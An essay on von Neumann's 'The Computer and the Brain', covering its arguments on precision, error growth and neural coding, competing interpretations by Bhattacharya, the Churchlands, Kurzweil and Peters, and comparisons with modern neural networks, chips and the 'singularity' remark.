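The machines need twelve decimals because their calculations are long. Small random errors partly cancel, so after *N* operations the total error is only about √*N* times the error of a single one. This accumulation is too slow to explain the need for twelve decimals. For an error of one part in 10¹² to grow to one part in 10³, √*N* would have to be 10⁹, which means 10¹⁸ operations. A fast machine that ran for 48 hours on one problem performed about 10¹⁰.

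But later operations can also magnify earlier errors. Von Neumann supposes that each operation increases an existing error by 5%. After *n* operations the error is 1.05ⁿ times its original size. For *n* = 425 this is about 10⁹, which is enough to turn an error in the twelfth decimal place into one in the third.

If the same calculation starts with an error of 1%, the error is still below 1.2% after three steps, but it is over 11% after 50 steps and larger than the number being calculated after 95. A machine that works to two decimal places can therefore give a usable result after a few steps of this kind, but not after a few hundred.

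Von Neumann thought the nervous system must do arithmetic of some sort, because it controls things like body temperature and blood chemistry, which a human designer would describe with numbers. Experience with computers suggested that it should work to ten or twelve decimal places. He said this conclusion was worth reaching because of its "absolute implausibility".

It is implausible because of how nerves transmit quantities. After a cell fires, nothing can make it fire again for a brief period, and for a while after that only a stronger stimulus than usual can. A strong stimulus therefore triggers the next pulse sooner than a weak one, which works only once the cell has recovered further. The stronger the stimulus, the higher the frequency of pulses, usually between 50 and 200 a second. Physiologists had observed this in fibres of the optic nerve and in nerves that sense pressure.

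Von Neumann thought such a system could manage two or three decimals. Earlier in the book, he gives a rule that a precision of one part in a hundred takes about a hundred pulses, so a fibre firing at its fastest needs half a second for two decimals and five seconds for three. Twelve decimals would take about 160 years. Three decimals seem optimistic for a single fibre, though many fibres working together could do better.

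In exchange, the system tolerates errors well. In binary notation, 64 is a 1 followed by six 0s, and if the pulse that represents the 1 goes missing, the number becomes zero. If 64 pulses in a given period stand for 64, losing one gives 63. Von Neumann calls this second notation statistical because its meaning lies in the average rate of pulses. His bundles of lines in the 1952 lectures tolerated faults in a similar way. He writes that in the nervous system "a deterioration in arithmetics has been traded for an improvement in logics". He adds that the brain might also carry information in the correlations between pulses on different fibres.

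This part of the book bears on a dispute about how analog von Neumann thought the brain was. The Churchlands write that the brain is "a massively parallel analog machine" and that von Neumann suggests as much. Understanding Society replies that they overstate the analog side and that the view is more theirs than his. The reply is mostly right, since von Neumann says explicitly that the nervous system is probably mostly digital. But when he discusses computers, he classes numbers expressed by the density of pulses as part analog and part digital. His own word "mixed" describes his position better than "analog" or "digital" does.

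### Few steps, and another mathematics

If the brain's numbers are imprecise and long calculations magnify errors, its calculations can't be long. Von Neumann concludes that the brain works with less logical and arithmetical depth than people are used to in mathematics, meaning fewer steps that each depend on the one before. His example is the retina, which reorganises an image in just three successive synapses.

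The argument has gaps. The 5% growth is an illustration, and von Neumann says that much of the art of computing is keeping such growth down. A process that keeps measuring and correcting its result, as the control of body temperature must, can run indefinitely without accumulating errors. Von Neumann also moves quickly from arithmetic to logic. A chain of yes-or-no decisions does not lose precision the way a chain of multiplications does, because each neuron that fires produces a fresh standard pulse. His case for shallow arithmetic is therefore better than his case for shallow logic, for which he has little evidence beyond the retina, which is only the first stage of vision.

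Von Neumann then turns to the brain's language, the system of signals it uses to represent numbers and carry out logical steps. He does not mean anything like an inner English or Hungarian. He compares mathematics to Greek and Sanskrit, which are products of history and could have been different. Because the nervous system uses statistical signals and few steps, he thinks its mathematics must differ in structure from the kind people write down.

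When people do mathematics consciously, they may be using a secondary language that runs on the brain's primary one, just as the short code let a machine that could only add run instructions written for one that could multiply. If so, the written form of mathematics would be a poor guide to what the neurons are doing.

That much is reasonable, but it doesn't support von Neumann's larger hope that studying the brain would change how people see mathematics. If one machine can imitate any other, the same secondary language can run on very different primary ones, and learning about the primary language need not reveal anything new about the secondary. For example, multiplication is no different for a user whose machine does it by repeated addition. Von Neumann may have had an answer, but the manuscript ends there.

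### Bhattacharya's selection

Bhattacharya emphasizes the last of these arguments most. His story about the boy who asked for the brain's primary language leads to the idea on the final page of the lectures, but skips the reasoning about errors and precision that led von Neumann to it. Without that reasoning, the primary language sounds like a philosophical hunch, although in the lectures it is the conclusion of an engineering argument.

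The biography's introduction, in the extract published by Literary Hub, describes the work only as "lectures comparing computers and brains" and then mentions the bridge between neuroscience and computer science. It leaves out the component figures, the memory estimate, the codes and the argument from precision. Kurzweil's foreword, published nine years before the biography, uses a similar image, describing the two fields before von Neumann as "two islands with no bridge between them". Readers who know the lectures only from the introduction's description would probably expect them to explain how alike brains and computers are, although von Neumann was mainly interested in the differences.

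## What the book anticipated of neural networks and AI, 1958 to 2026

Bhattacharya makes his largest claim for the Yale lectures in his 2021 *Spectator* article, where he writes that they and von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata would together "launch the new field of AI". He is more careful in the biography's introduction, as Literary Hub prints it, and credits the lectures only with linking neuroscience and computer science. Neither piece mentions neural networks or names anything in the lectures that AI researchers later used.

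The dates weaken the larger claim. The name "artificial intelligence" goes back to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and Frank Rosenblatt had his perceptron, an early learning machine, running on an IBM computer in 1957. Yale did not publish the lectures until May 1958. Von Neumann's automata theory is a better candidate, because he was lecturing on it by 1948. Chivers (2021) credits his work on cellular automata, grids of squares that turn on and off by simple rules, with inspiring John McCarthy, who coined the field's name. If so, von Neumann contributed to the beginnings of AI, but not through the lectures.

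Even the claim that the lectures bridged computer science and neuroscience is doubtful. In their 2000 foreword, the Churchlands write that the two fields had gone on in "substantial isolation from each other" since the 1950s, which suggests that few people used any link the lectures made in the first forty years.

Some of the stronger phrases about von Neumann and AI come from people other than Bhattacharya. Robinson called him a "visionary thinker in artificial intelligence", and according to Penguin's blurb, he explained how to overcome the limits of brains and computers. Bhattacharya is vaguer in his introduction. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, he writes that von Neumann's ideas inform how people think about "the machines that could elevate us to unimaginable heights or destroy us completely".

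Bhattacharya is enthusiastic about current AI. His *AI is revolutionising mathematics* (May 2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed 60 years earlier. Bhattacharya reports that experts think the method is new, and he treats the result as more than an isolated case.

### Three other readings

The Churchlands find much more in the text than Bhattacharya does. They describe the brain as multiplying a long list of firing rates by an enormous table of synaptic strengths. If two cells fire at 50 and 100 pulses a second, and their synapses on a third cell have strengths of 0.5 and 0.2, the third cell receives 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 45. The brain does this for huge numbers of cells at once, and the Churchlands think von Neumann was speculating about this kind of strategy.

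The Churchlands' description fits an artificial neural network well. Mitchell Ostrow, a graduate student at MIT, calls such networks "basically just linear algebra" in Quanta Magazine's April 2025 article *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. But von Neumann's lectures include no table of strengths and no multiplication of firing rates. He supplied the parallel operation and the signalling by frequency, and the Churchlands added the rest from later research. Their word "analog" also goes further than his "mixed".

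In his 2012 foreword, Kurzweil says that von Neumann defines "the essential equivalence of the human brain and a computer". The lectures contain no such definition and are mainly about the differences between the two. Kurzweil also says that von Neumann prepared the lectures because he was confident that the hardware and software of human intelligence would eventually be available. Von Neumann himself says he did so because he hoped to learn something about mathematics.

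Kurzweil gives von Neumann's account of the neuron too much credit in one place and too little in another. He says the lectures describe a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. In a weighted sum, some inputs count more than others, but von Neumann's threshold is a minimum number of simultaneous pulses, all of which count equally. Von Neumann mentions that several axons from one cell sometimes form synapses on the same neighbour, which would let that cell count two or three times. He also thinks the position of the synapses may matter, but he doesn't develop either idea into a theory of weights.

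Kurzweil then says that people in von Neumann's time did not know that learning creates and destroys connections. That may be true, but some of them had suggested something close, and von Neumann reports their suggestion in the lectures as one possible form of memory.

The media historian Benjamin Peters takes nearly the opposite view. In *The Computer Never Was a Brain* (2018), he argues that von Neumann wanted to liken the computer to the brain and found that he couldn't. He thinks the analogy was "built to be broken", and he calls the "&" the most neglected part of the book's title. He also points out that if a neuron is digital because it either fires or doesn't, then so are a push button and a coin toss.

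Peters is right that most of the comparison concerns differences, but his main quotation doesn't support him. He says that von Neumann conceded the "absolute implausibility" of parts of the analogy. In the lectures, von Neumann uses that phrase for the conclusion that the brain calculates to ten or twelve decimal places. He rejects that figure but keeps the analogy, and on the next page he calls the nervous system "a computing machine" that works with only two or three.

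Peters also connects the lectures with the dying von Neumann's wish to free the mind from the body. But Yale's invitation and the cancer both date from 1955, not 1956 as Peters says, and the invitation came first. The subject had also interested von Neumann for years. His illness may have affected how he felt about the work, but it doesn't explain why he chose it.

### Threshold units, changing connections and learning

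Modern networks descend from the threshold neuron, which von Neumann took from McCulloch and Pitts. In the lectures, he mainly added doubts about whether real cells are so simple.

The passage on changing connections is more striking today, because a trained network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. But von Neumann credited such proposals to other authors, and the psychologist Donald Hebb had published a similar one in 1949. Quanta Magazine summarises Hebb's idea as the strengthening of pathways with use and their weakening without it, or "neurons that fire together, wire together". The slogan requires both cells to be active, whereas von Neumann's version depends only on how much a connection is used.

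The lectures have no learning rule, a procedure for deciding which connections to change when a network gets something wrong. Rosenblatt's perceptron, which had one, gave each connection a weight, a number that sets how much the input counts, and adjusted the weights according to whether its answers were right.

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 2. It fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". To make it compute "or", a trainer can add 1 to the weight of each active input whenever the unit should have fired but didn't, and subtract 1 whenever it fired but shouldn't have. The trainer turns on the first input alone. The sum is 1, so the unit doesn't fire, and the first weight rises to 2. The same happens with the second input. Now either input reaches the threshold by itself, and the unit computes "or". The trainer only had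 to mark the unit's answers right or wrong, whereas the designer of a McCulloch-Pitts neuron would have had to work out the right threshold in advance.

This rule is not enough for a network with several layers, because a wrong answer at the end doesn't show which earlier weights caused it. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues published an influential paper on the method in 1986. Nothing in the lectures points towards backpropagation, which, according to Quanta Magazine, wasn't directly based on neuroscience.

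### Parallel chips, rough numbers and many layers

Von Neumann expected large, efficient artificial machines to be more serial than brains. For AI this turned out to be wrong. Nvidia rates the B200, an AI chip it announced in 2024, at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The chip's clock ticks about two billion times a second, so it must perform more than two million operations in each tick.

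Von Neumann's forecast failed because engineers learned to print very small transistors on chips, which the Churchlands say they can forgive him for not foreseeing. His reasoning has held up better, since it implies that a machine with billions of tiny parts should do many things at once.

Von Neumann's remarks on precision also look good. He thought the brain worked to two or three decimal places, and he wrote that no known computer could operate reliably with so few. Modern neural networks can operate at about that precision. Developers often train them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits, and the 8-bit formats hold about one. Developers keep some quantities, such as long running sums, at higher precision. Networks tolerate low precision elsewhere partly because each result depends on many inputs together, much as the meaning of a pulse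 train depends on many pulses. But von Neumann was describing the brain, and he did not suggest building computers this way.

Von Neumann also inferred from the brain's low precision that its calculations must be short. Modern neural networks are a problem for this argument because they use low-precision numbers in long calculations. If each layer increased an error by 5%, as in his illustration, 100 layers would multiply it by about 130, and an initial error of 1% would become larger than the answer itself. Designers prevent much of this growth by rescaling the numbers between layers.

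A language model that writes out its reasoning computes in an even longer chain of steps. It runs through all its layers for each word or piece of a word, and each piece depends on the ones before. With 100 layers and 10,000 pieces, the chain can be a million layers long. Small errors don't build up from piece to piece because the model outputs one definite piece of text each time, which removes any error too small to change the choice. A neuron's standard pulse removes small errors in the same way in a chain of yes-or-no steps.

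None of this refutes what von Neumann said about the brain. Kurzweil reports that people make sophisticated visual judgements in three or four neural cycles, which supports von Neumann. But a calculation doesn't have to be short just because its precision is low.

### One chip and one brain

*Of Brains and Computers* names von Neumann as one of the first people to compare brains and computers by measurement, and his comparison is easy to repeat with modern figures. Nvidia lists the B200 chip at 208 billion transistors and a maximum power of 1,000 watts, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹ watts per transistor. Quanta Magazine puts the brain at 86 billion neurons and about 20 watts, or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron. One tick of the chip's clock takes half a billionth of a second. For a neuron's reaction time, the table keeps von Neumann's figure of a hundredth of a second.

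| | Transistor of the 1950s | Transistor in the B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power, compared with a neuron | 10⁸ times as much | about 20 times as much |
| Speed, compared with a neuron | at least 10⁴ times as fast | about 2 × 10⁷ times as fast |
| Component actions for the same power | brain ahead by 10⁴ | chip ahead by about 10⁶ |

By von Neumann's measure, the brain once led computers by a factor of ten thousand and now trails them by a factor of a million. But a transistor is only a switch, and a chip needs hundreds or thousands of them to multiply two numbers, while a single neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses. Kirkpatrick (2025) also argues that neurons have more complex functions than transistors, and Quanta Magazine reports that a modern neural network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

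Von Neumann thought that one should probably count synapses, and doing so changes the result. The Churchlands estimate that the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each acting about 100 times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ actions a second. At 20 watts, that is 5 × 10¹⁴ actions per joule, about a hundred times the B200's 4.5 × 10¹² operations per joule. The difference depends heavily on the Churchlands' firing rate, which is closer to that of a busy neuron than to the average. If the average synapse acts once a second, the brain and the chip are about equally efficient.

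### Whether the differences matter

Many neuroscientists think artificial networks are very unlike brains. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that the McCulloch-Pitts framework is "complete rubbish" because nervous systems aren't wired that way. He gives the example of a maggot neuron that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and fires faster the more the maggot stretches. Von Neumann made much the same point about frequency using the nerves that sense pressure.

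The lectures do not cover some other differences. The brain releases chemicals called neuromodulators, which spread across whole regions and change how those regions behave over seconds or minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says, "you would have no idea where to put that in a neural network". The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* says that transformers, the networks behind most language models, lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time.

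The Transmitter also gives the obvious reply that AI has succeeded while moving away from neuroscience. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris similarly tells Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are discovering "new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating biology. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who studies neural circuits, thinks more biological detail would help, because artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a brain does. His claim is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT finding a new method for Erdős's problem a year later. A better argument for biological detail is his team's preliminary finding that networks learn better when their units fire at different rates.

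Price's result is also relevant to the last page of the lectures. ChatGPT learned mathematics from written text, which von Neumann would have called a secondary language, and it runs on rough arithmetic that looks nothing like a proof. This is quite close to his picture of human mathematics. But Price could get a solution without understanding that arithmetic, so the result doesn't support von Neumann's hope that the primary language would change how people see mathematics.

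Neuroscientists now also use artificial neural networks to study brains. Ev Fedorenko and her colleagues at MIT found that these networks and human brains process sentences in similar ways. This work is closer to von Neumann's stated purpose than building intelligent machines is.

### The "singularity" and the 1955 essay

The lectures don't predict when, or whether, machines will think. In 1948, von Neumann had rejected a common argument against thinking machines, but he also doubted that anyone could describe abilities such as vision well enough to build them. People who credit him with foreseeing superintelligence usually rely on a remark he made to his friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam.

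In a tribute published in 1958, Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that accelerating technology and changes in human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x is zero. In the remark as Ulam reports it, von Neumann mentions neither computers nor intelligence. The report relies on Ulam's memory of a conversation, and Peters credits Ulam with coining the term.

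Bhattacharya says that von Neumann coined the term "singularity". He then moves straight to speculation about artificial superintelligence, but attributes it to unnamed "thinkers". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay "The Technological Singularity" connects the term more clearly with intelligent machines, and Peters quotes it on the creation of entities with "greater than human intelligence".

Von Neumann's essay "Can We Survive Technology?" appeared in *Fortune* in June 1955, two months before he fell ill. According to Bhattacharya's summary in Literary Hub, von Neumann argues that weapons and telecommunications have made conflicts faster and larger, and that burning coal and oil is warming the planet. He discusses painting surfaces to change how much sunlight they reflect, and warns that countries could use control of the climate as a weapon. He also expected solid-state electronics to make computers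 much faster and so speed up automation. When he lists "patience, flexibility, intelligence" as the qualities needed for survival, he means human intelligence.

Von Neumann was more worried about computers in a private conversation ten years earlier. In the spring of 1945, exhausted after working on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, he told Klára that the computer would be even more important than the bomb and might be more dangerous, according to The Economist's *John von Neumann, not the coldest of cold warriors* (2021). The Nation adds that he foresaw disaster if people could not "keep pace with what they create".
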